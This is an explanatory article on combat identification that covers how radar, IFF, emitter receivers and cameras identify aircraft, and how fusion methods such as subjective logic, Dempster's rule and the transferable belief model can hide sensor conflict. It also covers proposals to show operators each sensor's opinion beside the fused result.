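# What operators need to see when several sensors identify a target automatically

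## How several sensors identify a target, and what the operator decides

Combat identification means determining what a detected object is, and whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile, with enough confidence to act. Armed forces need to identify aircraft, ships, vehicles and missiles, and they rarely rely on one sensor to do it. In a modern fighter or air-defence system, a computer combines reports from radar, radio receivers and cameras into one identification, often with a confidence level. Engineers call this step sensor fusion and its output the fused result. An operator must then decide whether to act on it.

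The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019), its doctrine manual on fighting for control of the air, requires a description of the object accurate enough "to support an engagement decision". It separates three levels of identification: allegiance (friend, foe or neutral), type of platform, and intent. Sensors mainly provide evidence of allegiance and type. People infer intent from cues such as course, speed and behaviour.

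### From first detection to a track

An unknown aircraft approaches a defended area. A surveillance radar sends out pulses, and each echo from the aircraft gives a bearing and a distance. After several echoes, the computer links them into a track, which is the system's running record of one detected object, with an estimated position and velocity and a margin of error. The system attaches all later evidence about identity to this track.

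Sometimes the track alone is enough to identify an aircraft. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, notes that few people would dispute that an aircraft is hostile if long-range radar has followed it since it took off from an enemy airfield. But the radar can lose an aircraft behind mountains, and when an echo reappears, it doesn't show where the flight began.

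Evidence can also be attached to the wrong track. William Farrell of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory gives an example in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022). An enemy aircraft and a civilian one, both correctly identified, fly close together and then separate. The radar data no longer show which is which, so each identification may now be attached to the wrong aircraft. An operator who does not know that the tracks crossed could make a catastrophic mistake.

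### What each sensor can reveal

An ordinary radar pulse lasts about a microsecond and is therefore some 300 metres long, so an aircraft shows up as a blob. But the spinning blades inside a jet engine shift the frequency of the echo in a way peculiar to that type of engine, which should at least separate fighters from transports. This identifies only the engine, and different aircraft can share one. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the example of the Boeing 757 airliner and the military C-17 transport. The method also depends on the angle between radar and target. Radars with much shorter pulses, still in development in 1993, were expected to resolve parts of the airframe. They need a catalogue of echo patterns for every potentially hostile aircraft from every side, because a side view looks nothing like a head-on view.

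Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio exchange in which an aircraft's transponder answers a coded query. In the Mark XII system, the American standard in 1993, the query went out at 1.03 gigahertz and the reply came back at 1.09. An encrypted mode let the transponder ignore queries that did not come from a friendly station. Despite its name, IFF confirms only friends. A missing reply may mean an enemy, a jammed signal, an ally without the equipment, or a pilot who has switched the transponder off. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had switched theirs off when entering enemy airspace in Vietnam, for fear that a query would trigger it and give them away. A reply can also be false, if an enemy sends a valid one it has recorded or guessed.

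A third source is the aircraft's own transmissions. Every radar and radio has characteristic frequencies and modulation, and radars also have characteristic pulse shapes and repetition rates. A passive receiver can compare these with a library of known emitters, but it detects nothing if the aircraft keeps its transmitters off. Here too, a match identifies the equipment, and allegiance has to be inferred from it. The match is misleading when both sides fly with the same equipment, as they did in the 1991 Gulf War.

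Cameras come closest to the way people ordinarily recognize things. Visible-light cameras need daylight and clear air, and even with a good view, one aircraft can be mistaken for another. The Soviet-built Su-27, for example, resembles the American F-14 from ahead or behind. Infrared cameras detect heat. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sensors Across the Spectrum* (1987), the band from 3 to 5 microns suits fires and missile plumes, though shielding the heat source can defeat it, while the band from 8 to 12 microns can detect the warmth of an aircraft's skin. In experiments on synthetic images, researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory found that mid-infrared made up for poor visible and near-infrared performance at night. In the early morning, visible and near-infrared made up for mid-infrared, in which targets then blended into their background.

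Two different situations look alike on a summary display. If an unknown aircraft gives no IFF reply and transmits nothing, the system lacks evidence. If it gives a valid friendly reply but its radar emissions match an enemy type, the evidence conflicts. Either one of those sensors is wrong, or the system has combined data from two aircraft into one track.

### Where the sensors come together

By this point the system holds four kinds of information about the aircraft. The examples in the table are invented.

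| Information | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | What a receiver physically picks up | An echo, or a burst of radio pulses |
| Track | The running record of one object | Heading south-west at 250 metres a second |
| Sensor output | One sensor's own classification, before combination | Emitter detection: a radar carried by enemy fighters |
| Fused result | One identification computed from all the sensors | Suspect, fighter, 85 per cent |

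Engineers can join the sensors at different points along this path, and the choice determines what a display can later show.

Measurement fusion combines the sensors' data near the start of processing. The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that links the air-defence sensors of a group of ships and aircraft, works this way. Bath, writing for the Johns Hopkins laboratory, explains that it merges all measurements of a target into one composite track, which remains continuous through manoeuvres and in crowded skies that would confuse the picture from a single sensor. If a system also computes identity from the pooled measurements, the individual sensors produce no separate identifications.

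In feature fusion, each sensor's processor extracts distinguishing features, such as a blade frequency, an outline or a heat pattern. A single classifier then uses all the features to produce one identity. A display could list the features, but operators would still have to infer an identity from them, and few could do that in the time they have.

Decision fusion classifies each sensor's data separately and then combines the results. Some sensors contribute a single category, and others contribute probabilities across several. Of the three methods, only this one leaves a separate classification for each sensor, ready to display. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) describes a version that follows a NATO standard. Each source makes a declaration in its own terms, such as whether a ship's identification signal has arrived. The software translates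 the declarations into a common set of categories, checks them for contradictions, and combines them mathematically into a recommended identity: unknown, assumed friend, friend, neutral, suspect or hostile.

Operators can see each sensor's classification only if it is kept. When one station sends another only its final identification over a tactical data link, Bodenmüller points out, the receiving station cannot assess the basis for it. Decision fusion, which combines the sensors' separate classifications, also loses detail that a joint calculation could have used. The Air Force Research Laboratory calls the decision-level part of its own system flexible and the feature-level part high-performance. A requirement to show every sensor's classification is partly a requirement about the architecture, because designers who fuse the data earlier would have to run a separate classifier for each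 sensor just to display its result.

### Why the computer took over from the pilot

Before sensor fusion was automated, pilots combined the data themselves. Fighters of the 1960s and 1970s carried several sensors, each with its own display. Edward Waltz of the Bendix Corporation described the pilot's task at a military seminar that Air & Space Forces Magazine covered in 1987. A square display showed radar targets by range and bearing, and a separate circular one showed which enemy radars were illuminating the aircraft. The pilot "combined such data in his head" by converting one set of coordinates into the other, matching each illumination to a radar target, and judging the target's identity from its type of radar and the way it was flying.

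According to Waltz, the first automated systems were meant to reduce the operator's workload, handle more targets with faster updates, make it harder for an enemy to blind the system by jamming one sensor, and improve identification.

An intermediate cockpit design put every sensor's tracks on one screen without merging them. Skaff (2013), of the F-35's manufacturer Lockheed Martin, says this gave the pilot one place to look but cluttered the screen, because all the data from every sensor and data link appeared at once. In response, fighter designers replaced this simplest way of showing all the sensor outputs with the fusion engine, software that merges both the tracks and the identities.

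There are also technical reasons to fuse sensor data, besides reducing workload. Newman and Mitzel, also of the Johns Hopkins laboratory, name a statistical gain from combining independent observations, a geometric gain from sensors in different places, and the chance to offset one sensor's weakness with another's strength. For example, one sensor may observe a target through fog that hides it from another, and a decoy built to fool one kind of sensor has to fool the others as well. Range is another reason to combine sensors. *Non-Cooperative Air Target Identification Using Radar* (1998), a NATO research volume, still called rapid and reliable identification at the full range of sensors and weapons a challenging problem. These are good reasons for a computer to combine the data, but they don't settle how much of its working the operator should see.

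### A fused display in service

The F-35 fighter is a current example of this arrangement, with more than 1,300 aircraft in service (Lockheed Martin, 2026). The pilot sees threat symbols on the helmet visor, and a wide cockpit screen can show sensor feeds and other information (The War Zone, *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*, 2026).

*F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018) describes how the aircraft's software produces the symbols on the display. The software receives measurements and tracks from the aircraft's own sensors and from other aircraft. It determines whether each one belongs to an existing track, then updates its estimate of the target's allegiance, class and type, with a confidence. About once a second, it checks which tracks still lack information and directs the sensors to collect it. Another function,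 which the pilot can program, tests whether the evidence meets the rules of engagement for declaring an identity.

The combined picture includes second-hand reports from allies, which a Lockheed Martin engineer called "rumors" in an interview with Aviation Today (2018). The aircraft transmits only what it has observed itself, so a report does not come back to its source as apparent confirmation.

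The pilot interface also has a setting that makes the fusion engine pass on only one chosen sensor's track. According to SLDinfo's *The F-35 Combat Systems Fusion “Engine”*, engineers added it because they feared that test pilots could not otherwise isolate a single sensor to test it.

Systems may soon use less transparent methods to combine sensor data. In a flight test that Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026, a machine-learning model resolved ambiguities among emitters and put its own combat identification on the pilot's display.

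### What is left for the person

When the sensors' fused result is "hostile", someone must still decide whether to fire. Rules of engagement, the orders that state when forces may use their weapons, set the confidence an identification must reach. Commanders decide who holds the authority to engage, and they may keep it at a higher level when identification is difficult. Caution can also weaken defence. In the 1991 Gulf War, American commanders kept Patriot missile batteries under a standing order not to fire at aircraft. The batteries shot down no friendly aircraft, but they played essentially no part in defence against enemy aircraft.

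Military writers distinguish between an operator in the decision loop and one on the loop. An operator in the loop takes part in the decision, and the engagement waits for approval, so the display has to show grounds for approving it. An operator on the loop watches and can intervene, but the engagement proceeds unless someone stops it. The display therefore first has to give this operator a reason to look at one track rather than forty others.

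The autonomy that armed forces will allow machines varies with the setting. *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles*, an article in Inside Unmanned Systems, describes a recent American handbook on defence against drones that separates automation of routine tasks from autonomy. In the handbook, autonomy is tied to rules of engagement, civilian risk and legal accountability, and is expected to be greater in contested combat than in protecting the homeland.

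Requiring an operator's approval does not guarantee that the operator checks the identification, since people may follow a recommendation without comparing it with other evidence, which is called automation bias. An operator who has only the fused result has little to compare it with. Lockheed Martin takes the opposing view that operators "don't have time to synthesize data in combat".

The question is whether operators who must approve, reject or halt an automated identification decide better when they see each sensor's reading as well as the fused result. If they do, the next questions are under what conditions, and whether the improvement outweighs the time they lose and the errors they make when combining the readings themselves.

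## How fusion produces one answer, and what it hides

Engineers can choose among several mathematical rules for decision fusion, which combines the sensors' separate classifications. The rules differ most in how they handle conflict, or disagreement between sensor outputs about what an object is. Most leave little or no trace of this conflict in the fused result.

### Opinions and the consensus operator

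A single probability cannot separate conflict from a lack of evidence, since either may come out at 50 per cent. Subjective logic, a form of probabilistic reasoning that Audun Jøsang of the University of Oslo has developed since the 1990s, adds a number for the evidence that is missing. Jøsang's *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (2001) uses the word "opinion" for a belief in this form. An opinion about a claim such as "this aircraft is hostile" has three parts:

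- belief (b), the support for the claim
- disbelief (d), the support for its opposite
- uncertainty (u), the share that supports neither

The three parts each lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. An opinion of (0, 0, 1) means total ignorance, while (0.5, 0.5, 0) means that the evidence for and against is exactly balanced and no uncertainty remains.

Jøsang (2007), in *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs*, also gives each opinion a base rate (a), the probability of the claim before any evidence arrives. The expected probability is then b + a·u. With a base rate of one half, total ignorance and evenly balanced evidence both give 50 per cent, so a display that converts opinions into percentages loses the distinction again. Couch and Miller (2025), in *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, proposed using subjective logic for combat identification, with a cockpit display that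 shows the opinions themselves.

The consensus operator combines two opinions from independent sources, (b₁, d₁, u₁) and (b₂, d₂, u₂), into one:

- b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / κ
- d = (d₁u₂ + d₂u₁) / κ
- u = u₁u₂ / κ
- where κ = u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂

The formula multiplies each source's belief by the other source's uncertainty, so the more certain source has more influence. Dividing by κ makes the three parts add up to one again. With more than two sources, the computer fuses two of them and then brings in the others one at a time, in any order.

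The fusion operator is easier to understand as a sum of evidence. Jøsang (2018), in *Categories of Belief Fusion*, derives it by treating each opinion as a tally of observations, with 2b/u for the claim and 2d/u against it. The 2 is a convention that sets the weight of the base rate. An opinion of (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) corresponds to six observations for and two against. Fusing several opinions means adding their tallies and converting the totals back into an opinion. Belief is the number of observations for the claim divided by the total number plus two, and uncertainty is two divided by the same figure.

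### Three situations with the same fused result

Suppose a system has three reports on whether an aircraft is hostile. The numbers here are invented, and the results are rounded.

In one example, three independent sensors each report a belief of 0.60 that the target is hostile, a disbelief of 0.20 and an uncertainty of 0.20. All three lean towards "hostile", but none is very sure. For the first two, κ is 0.36, and the fusion operator gives (0.67, 0.22, 0.11). Adding the third gives (0.69, 0.23, 0.08). The combined evidence amounts to 18 observations for "hostile" and 6 against.

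In another case, two sensors each report (0.818, 0, 0.182), which means nine observations that the aircraft is hostile and none that it isn't. The third reports (0, 0.75, 0.25), which means none that it is hostile and six that it isn't. The total is again 18 to 6, so the fused result is again (0.69, 0.23, 0.08).

Finally, suppose that only one sensor has observed the aircraft, with a result of (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). Its report reaches the system directly, then over a data link from a ship, and then in a summary from a command post. The system treats these as three independent sources, so it adds six and two to its totals three times and also arrives at (0.69, 0.23, 0.08).

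An operator who knew the inputs would act differently in each situation. When three sensors point to the same identification, the operator has no reason to suspect any particular one. If the rules of engagement require more confidence, the operator needs more evidence from any of the three. When the same report has arrived three times, the true uncertainty is 0.20 instead of 0.08, and the operator first needs a second source.

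The operator needs to investigate the two-against-one split. If the dissenting output comes from a valid friendly IFF reply, and the other two come from an engine signature and a radar type that both sides use, the operator has good reason to hold fire and query the aircraft again. If it comes from a camera looking into haze, the operator may disregard it. The result depends heavily on which outputs are disregarded. The fused opinion is (0.90, 0, 0.10) without the dissenting sensor and (0, 0.75, 0.25) without the other two.

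The fused result is identical in all three situations, so it cannot guide this choice. More training or a closer look would not help, because fusion reduces six independent numbers to two. Each of the three opinions contributes two independent numbers, since its third part follows from the other two. Many combinations of inputs add up to 18 for and 6 against, and the total does not show which one produced it.

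Software can recover a missing input from the fused opinion if it has kept all the others, by subtracting their tallies. Jøsang calls this fission. In the split case, a system that still had the two agreeing outputs could recover the third, (0, 0.75, 0.25), exactly. A station that receives only the fused opinion over a data link can't do this, because it has none of the inputs.

When the system adds up the evidence, the operator loses the warning contained in how the sensors disagreed. The totals are all that matter if the sensors make independent observations of the same object and every observation deserves equal weight, but the split itself is evidence against those assumptions. If 18 observations for and 6 against fell at random among the sensors, nine to each of the two that agree and six to the dissenting one, the chance that all six contrary observations would fall to the dissenting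 sensor is 1 in 134,596. The tallies are a mathematical device, so the exact figure should not be taken literally. But a split this clean suggests a faulty sensor, a deceptive signal or two aircraft in one track much more than it suggests chance.

### Double counting

The consensus operator requires independent sources. If the same evidence is entered repeatedly, the uncertainty shrinks each time even though there is no new information. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025), which applies the same formula to labels from human annotators, notes that uncertainty tends towards zero as more opinions are fused. For example, entering a report of (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) for belief, disbelief and uncertainty ten times gives (0.73, 0.24, 0.02), and with more repeats belief approaches 0.75. With a base rate of one half, the displayed probability rises only from 70 per cent to just under 75, so the harm is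 mostly the unjustified confidence attached to it.

Jøsang has a separate averaging operator for sources that share their evidence, and compares them to a jury, where adding jurors does not add evidence because they all watched the same trial. The operator takes the mean of the tallies instead of their sum. For the report that arrived three times, it correctly returns (0.60, 0.20, 0.20).

But the designer has to know in advance which operator fits. If the three sensors are independent, averaging discards two thirds of their evidence. It also doesn't reveal the split, because the three tallies in that case again average six for and two against. All three situations now fuse to (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), so they are as hard to tell apart as before.

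Real sensors often fall between the two cases. Two infrared cameras looking through the same haze make separate measurements, but the haze can cause the same error in both, so neither adding nor averaging describes them well.

It is better to prevent double counting before fusion, as the F-35 does by transmitting only what it has observed itself. That requires each report to carry a record of its origin. Without that record, showing an operator three separate sensor outputs is no safer and could even make a double-counting error more persuasive, because one report that arrives by three routes looks like three sensors in agreement.

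### Dempster's rule and the two doctors

Dempster–Shafer theory, an older method, also lets a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. The source distributes its belief, called mass, over sets of possibilities. An emitter detection might put 0.7 on "fighter or bomber" without dividing it between the two, and the remaining 0.3 on the full set of possibilities. Zadeh (1986) wrote in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* that the theory had attracted considerable attention in artificial intelligence as a way to handle uncertainty in expert systems.

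Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying every mass from one with every mass from the other. Each product goes to whatever the two sets have in common. If they have nothing in common, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest until it adds up to one:

m(A) = [sum of m₁(X)·m₂(Y) over all pairs whose overlap is A] / (1 − K)

Here K is the sum of the products for all pairs that do not overlap.

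Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection in 1984. *Zadeh Example*, part of the documentation for a statistics package, gives a version in which two doctors examine a patient. One is 99 per cent sure of meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1 per cent chance. The other is 99 per cent sure of concussion and also gives a brain tumour 1 per cent. The tumour is the only diagnosis both allow, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. All other combinations conflict, so K, the total conflict, is 0.9999. The rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001, so the result is certainty that the patient has a brain tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

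The same arithmetic applies to an aircraft. Suppose one sensor output gives 99 per cent for a civilian airliner, another gives 99 per cent for a friendly transport, and each gives the remaining 1 per cent to an enemy fighter. The fused result is 100 per cent for an enemy fighter, even though both outputs indicate that the aircraft is almost certainly harmless. Farrell points out that ordinary Bayesian inference gives the same result, because it also rescales the remaining possibilities.

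Jøsang defends the rule by arguing that Zadeh applied it to the wrong kind of problem. In Jøsang's example, Zadeh's percentages describe the preferences of two friends choosing a film. Each strongly prefers a film that the other refuses to see, and both would just about accept a third, so the third film is a sensible answer. Dempster's rule fits sources that state firm constraints, all of which must hold, but not sources that may be mistaken, such as doctors and sensors.

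The paradox also depends on sources that allow no room for error. In Jøsang's second version of the example, each friend gives 98 per cent to the favourite, 1 per cent to the compromise and 1 per cent to indifference. The two favourites now get 49 per cent each, and the compromise drops to 1.5 per cent. A designer can therefore avoid absurd certainty by including some uncertainty in every sensor output. However, the result still doesn't show the conflict, even though K is still 0.98, which means the rule has discarded 98 per cent of the combined mass.

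Other rules reassign the conflicting mass instead of discarding it. *Generalized proportional conflict redistribution rule applied to Sonar imagery and Radar targets* (Martin and Osswald, 2018) describes several. The Dubois and Prade rule assigns the mass to an either-or statement. In Zadeh's example of the doctors, it puts 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion", which at least shows the reader that the question is open. Proportional redistribution returns the mass to the possibilities that produced it. In one of Martin and Osswald's examples, two experts classify a patch of seabed as rock or sand, and their conflict amounts to 0.12. The rule returns 0.09 of this to rock and 0.03 to sand. The resulting totals, 0.69 for rock and 0.11 for sand, don't show that the experts disagreed.

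Martin and Osswald argue that the best fusion rule for an application is the one that gives the best final decisions, and they judge rules for recognizing aircraft by the share of correct classifications. That test is reasonable for a system that acts on its own output, but it does not measure whether a person who must approve the output could notice that something was wrong.

### Keeping the conflict as a number

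The transferable belief model, which Smets first published in 1990, multiplies masses as Dempster's rule does but does not rescale them. It assigns the conflicting mass to the empty set, meaning none of the listed possibilities. For the two doctors, this gives 0.0001 to the shared diagnosis and 0.9999 to the empty set. Farrell recommends the model for combat identification partly because a system's list of aircraft types may be incomplete. An operator should not get a confident identification merely because every other type on the list fits even worse.

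Farrell reads the 0.9999 as belief that the patient has something neither doctor considered. It could equally mean that one of the doctors is wrong. For an aircraft, the problem could also be, for example, a faulty sensor, an enemy's false signal or evidence that belongs to another track, and operators can't tell which from the number alone.

The operator does not automatically see the conflict mass either. To produce a probability for decisions, the model takes the remaining masses, splits any mass on a set evenly among its members and divides by one minus the conflict. For the two doctors, it again divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, so the probability of the shared diagnosis is 100 per cent, as with Dempster's rule. The operator can see the conflict only if the display shows the conflict mass next to the probability.

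Farrell's system then condenses the output once more. In a test with a list of 754 object types, three kinds of evidence (maximum speed, maximum altitude and a friend-or-foe declaration) left 19 types with some probability. Farrell considered that too many to show a busy operator. The software replaced them with the shortest list of broader categories that stayed within a set limit on lost information, which had two entries. The shorter list lost nothing here because the types within each category were equally probable. The procedure measures only the detail lost about the type of object, so it does not account for what the operator loses about the sensors.

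The following table applies the rules to the three situations from the hostile-aircraft example. An opinion's uncertainty becomes mass on the full set of possibilities, a translation that Jøsang also uses. The last row gives the conflict mass for each pair of reports.

| | Three sensors lean towards "hostile" | Two sensors against one | One report counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus operator | (0.69, 0.23, 0.08) | (0.69, 0.23, 0.08) | (0.69, 0.23, 0.08) |
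| Averaging operator | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) |
| Dempster's rule | (0.89, 0.10, 0.01) | (0.88, 0.09, 0.03) | (0.89, 0.10, 0.01) |
| Conflict mass, all three reports | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Conflict mass, pair by pair | 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 | 0, 0.61, 0.61 | 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 |

The conflict mass is higher for the split, at 0.73 compared with 0.43. It is the same for three real sensors as for one report counted three times, because the calculation uses the same inputs in both cases.

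The conflict mass is also awkward to use as an alarm. Three identical reports still produce 0.43, because each report contains both belief and disbelief, and the calculation counts the belief in one report as conflicting with the disbelief in another. The figure grows with the number of reports. Ten identical reports of (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) would give 0.89, higher than the figure for the three sensors that actually disagreed. An operator who read the conflict mass as the amount of disagreement would be misled, and a designer could not set one alarm threshold for all tracks.

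The total does not show which sensor disagrees with the others. It is 0.73 whether that sensor is the IFF receiver or the camera, although the operator's next step depends on which one it is. The pair-by-pair figures do show this, because two of the sensors have no conflict with each other and both conflict strongly with the third. A computer could use these figures to name the disagreeing sensor on the display, which may be quicker to read than three full sets of numbers, but it would still have to keep the separate sensor outputs to do so.

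### Evidence on the wrong track

All these rules assume that the evidence belongs to the object being identified. Farrell gives a numerical example in which the tracks of an enemy aircraft and a civilian aircraft cross. Before the crossing, one track is rated 0.9 for enemy and 0.1 for civilian, and the other is rated the reverse.

When two tracks meet, systems have traditionally done one of two things, according to Farrell. Some mark both tracks as unknown, which throws away everything learned so far. Others leave the identifications as they were, and each has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong. In that case, the operator sees a confident identification with no sign that the tracks met.

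Farrell's alternative combines the two sets of evidence with a rule for "one or the other". It multiplies the masses as before, but assigns each product to the full set of identities that either source allows, instead of only those that both allow. Both tracks then carry 0.09 for enemy, 0.09 for civilian and 0.82 for "enemy or civilian", which gives each identity a probability of 50 per cent. If a sensor later observes one of the aircraft and gives 0.9 for civilian, that track returns to 90 per cent civilian. The system can also infer that the other aircraft is probably the enemy.

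After two aircraft cross, an operator who sees 50 per cent still has good evidence about both, and one clear look at either would settle both identities. This is a different problem from having sensors that have found nothing or contradict one another, but the operator can't recognise it from the percentage or the conflict mass. The "one or the other" rule produces no conflict, so the conflict mass is zero when the identification is least reliable.

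The software also has to detect when two tracks cross. Farrell's method compares their positions and velocities, allowing for margins of error, and marks the tracks as ambiguous when the statistical distance between them falls below 10.6. It treats them as distinct again only when that distance rises above 12.6, so that they do not flicker between the two states. If the test misses a crossing, each track keeps its old identification.

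Evidence that arrives late is harder to assign to the right track. In another of Farrell's examples, an image taken at minute 70 reaches the system at minute 150. The software first has to find which tracks existed and were clearly separate at minute 70, then match the image to one of them. But that track merged with another at minute 140, so the image's evidence now applies to both.

Displaying each sensor's output separately would help operators catch some of these errors. If the evidence on a track comes from two different aircraft, the outputs are likely to conflict, and an operator could see the conflict. But if two tracks have completely swapped identities, the outputs on each track may all agree and still describe the wrong aircraft, which would make a false identification look well supported. To catch this error, an operator needs to know when each piece of evidence was attached to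 the track and whether the track has been ambiguous since.

### Learned fusion without separate verdicts

Unlike the rules above, feature fusion does not start with a classification from each sensor, and recent systems often use neural networks to do it. *FDCT* (Sami, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes one such system that classifies vehicles and ships from visible and infrared images. The system extracts features from both images, converts them into a shared representation, and passes the joined result to a single classifier. On four image collections, it outperformed single-sensor classifiers and several other fusion methods.

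The network therefore cannot display a separate identification for each image. Its training also rewards similar representations for visible and infrared images of the same target, to reduce misalignment between the sensors. This presumably helps accuracy when both images show the same thing, but it might also weaken signs of a real discrepancy before they reach the classifier. Sami and colleagues did not design the system to report discrepancies, and the accuracy figures do not measure whether this weakening occurs.

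*Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV Classification Based on Feature Maps* (Sakellariou, Votis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a thermal camera, an optical camera and a radar to distinguish drones from false alarms such as birds. The team recorded drone flights in an open area in Greece over three days, at distances of up to 1,300 metres. Each sensor has its own neural network, and a fusion network takes features from inside all three. It outputs one number, and anything above 0.5 counts as a drone.

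The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of drones found. It rose from 0.91 with the thermal camera alone to 0.93 with both cameras and 0.95 with all three sensors. With all three, the network missed 13 of 435 drone samples, and 92 of its 514 drone alarms were false, almost one in five. An operator who received a drone alarm would see a single score, not whether all three sensors supported it.

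The scores may overstate the gain from fusion because the three versions were tested on different samples. The researchers discarded detections they could not match across sensors, and the test set shrank from 3,209 samples for one sensor to 1,956 for three. Some of the improvement may come from losing the difficult cases. Sakellariou and colleagues acknowledge that in live use the discarded detections could have supported an alarm from one sensor, and they recommend using one- or two-sensor models when data are missing.

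The researchers matched each pair of camera detections with the radar detection closest in time that had the same correct label. A camera view of a drone therefore always came with a radar detection of a drone, never one of a passing bird. A live system does not know the correct labels and will sometimes pair a drone with a bird. The test excluded one of the main sources of conflict between sensors, so its results cannot show how the network would respond to it.

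This system could still show a classification for each sensor, since the separate networks also produce their own. But the fusion network combines the underlying features rather than those classifications, so it can respond to patterns across sensors, such as a hot spot that coincides with a compact shape in the optical image. The fused score might therefore be high when every separate classification is weak, or low when they are strong. The separate classifications would give an operator or investigator other assessments of the target, but could not explain how the network reached its answer, whereas simple arithmetic is enough to check the consensus operator's result against the displayed opinions.

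## The argument for showing each sensor beside the fused result

The argument for showing each sensor's output starts from the operator's responsibility for any engagement they approve. Supporters say that nobody can responsibly approve an identification without knowing what it is based on, and a fused result can look the same whether or not the sensors agreed. The argument depends on five claims, and evidence could refute any one of them without refuting the others.

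| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The operator is accountable for the decision | The operator's approval makes no practical difference to what the system does |
| Judging an identification requires seeing its basis | Operators who see only the fused result catch as many errors as those who also see the sensor outputs |
| The operator knows things about the situation that the sensors do not measure | Software can use the same knowledge, and uses it better |
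| A fused result alone gives no ground for overruling it | Operators correctly overrule fused results without seeing the sensor outputs |
| Sensor outputs alone take too long to combine | Operators combine them accurately in the time they have |

Who should be held accountable for a mistake is partly a moral question that no experiment can settle, but experiments and inquiries can establish whether the person held accountable could have prevented it.

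The claim about time explains why the argument is for showing both the sensor outputs and the fused result. Operators would not need the fused result if they could combine the sensor outputs quickly and well. But if they combine them badly, they need the fused result more than the sensor outputs, which might lead them away from it.

Farrell requires only that an automated identification convey its uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to the user. A designer might achieve this with a more informative fused result, without showing each sensor's output.

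### A cockpit display with every sensor's opinion

In July 2025 Couch and Miller, of the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school, used this argument to design a cockpit display. They start from a military model of decision-making, a loop in which a person observes, orients (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. People can need seconds or minutes to complete the loop. Software could be much faster, and Couch and Miller acknowledge that it may also reduce the errors people make through bias or limited processing power. But software often responds to a limited set of factors, and current law and ethics do not clearly define who is accountable when its decision breaks legal or social norms. Couch and Miller therefore want people and software to work as a team, as a 2025 Air Force doctrine note on artificial intelligence recommends for safety-critical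 systems.

Their system works in five steps:

1. The sensors pick up signals from the aircraft.
2. The system determines a confidence that the aircraft belongs to each class, such as friend, neutral or enemy, and a confidence that it does not. Whatever remains is ignorance.
3. It fuses the entities that the sensors have detected.
4. It computes overall confidence values.
5. The display puts each sensor's opinion beside the overall one.

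When an aircraft is clearly friendly, seeing each sensor's opinion adds little to what the pilot learns from the total. The separate opinions matter in Couch and Miller's second example, where the overall belief is "enemy" but one sensor supports "neutral". The table below uses invented numbers to show what a pilot might see in such a case. The bottom row comes from the consensus operator, which adds up the evidence behind each opinion.

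| | Friend | Neutral | Enemy | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Sensor B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Sensor C | 0 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Fused result | 0 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

Belief in "enemy" rises to 0.86 if the pilot has reason to distrust sensor A, and falls to 0.10 if the pilot distrusts B and C instead. Couch and Miller expect pilots to use what they know about the operation to decide which sensors to rely on, or to gather more information.

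The sensor numbers in the paper's example are inconsistent. Sensor 2 is the one that supports "neutral", but it is also listed with sensor 3 as strongly supporting "enemy". A strong belief in one class leaves little for the other, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. The error doesn't affect the design, but on a real display it would send the pilot to the wrong sensor.

Couch and Miller report no test with pilots or any other users. Their example shows that a display can present a conflict, but not whether pilots would notice it in time or respond to it well.

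A master's thesis that Miller supervised at the institute had already applied subjective logic to identification in air-to-air combat. It found that the automated aids available to fighter crews cover only a narrow part of the task and suit teamwork poorly. The thesis used interdependence analysis, in which an analyst breaks a job into small tasks and works out, for each one, whether the person or the machine can do it alone, how the other could help, and what information each would need about the other's work. The analysis identified the "orient" step as the most important for making identification more reliable or efficient. The thesis then added subjective logic to a model of the task to increase observability, which is how well a person can see what an automated system is doing and on what basis.

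This is a reason to help crews interpret what the sensors detect, but it does not show that sensor outputs are the best way to help. A more accurate fused result would also support the orient step. The thesis demonstrated potential usefulness in a model and called for further research. A later paper by Miller and Todd, *Applying a Systems Modeling Language Extension to Human–AI Team Design* (2026), describes a general method for modelling teams of people and AI.

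### Whether commanders need the reasons

The US Navy tested a related idea on experienced officers in the 1990s, in a research programme it set up after one of its cruisers shot down an Iranian airliner. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe the resulting display for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer. They distinguish a command display, which gives instructions without reasons, from a status display, which shows what is known about the situation. A fused result that reads only "hostile" leaves out the reasons, as a command display does, though it is not an order to fire.

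According to Hutchins and colleagues, a user who receives only a command has to work backwards from the action to interpret the situation. Before ordering an engagement, a commander would want to run through a mental checklist of reasons for it. Officers who tried early versions of the display said they wanted access to the raw data when deciding whether to engage, so the designers made the data available on request for any contact.

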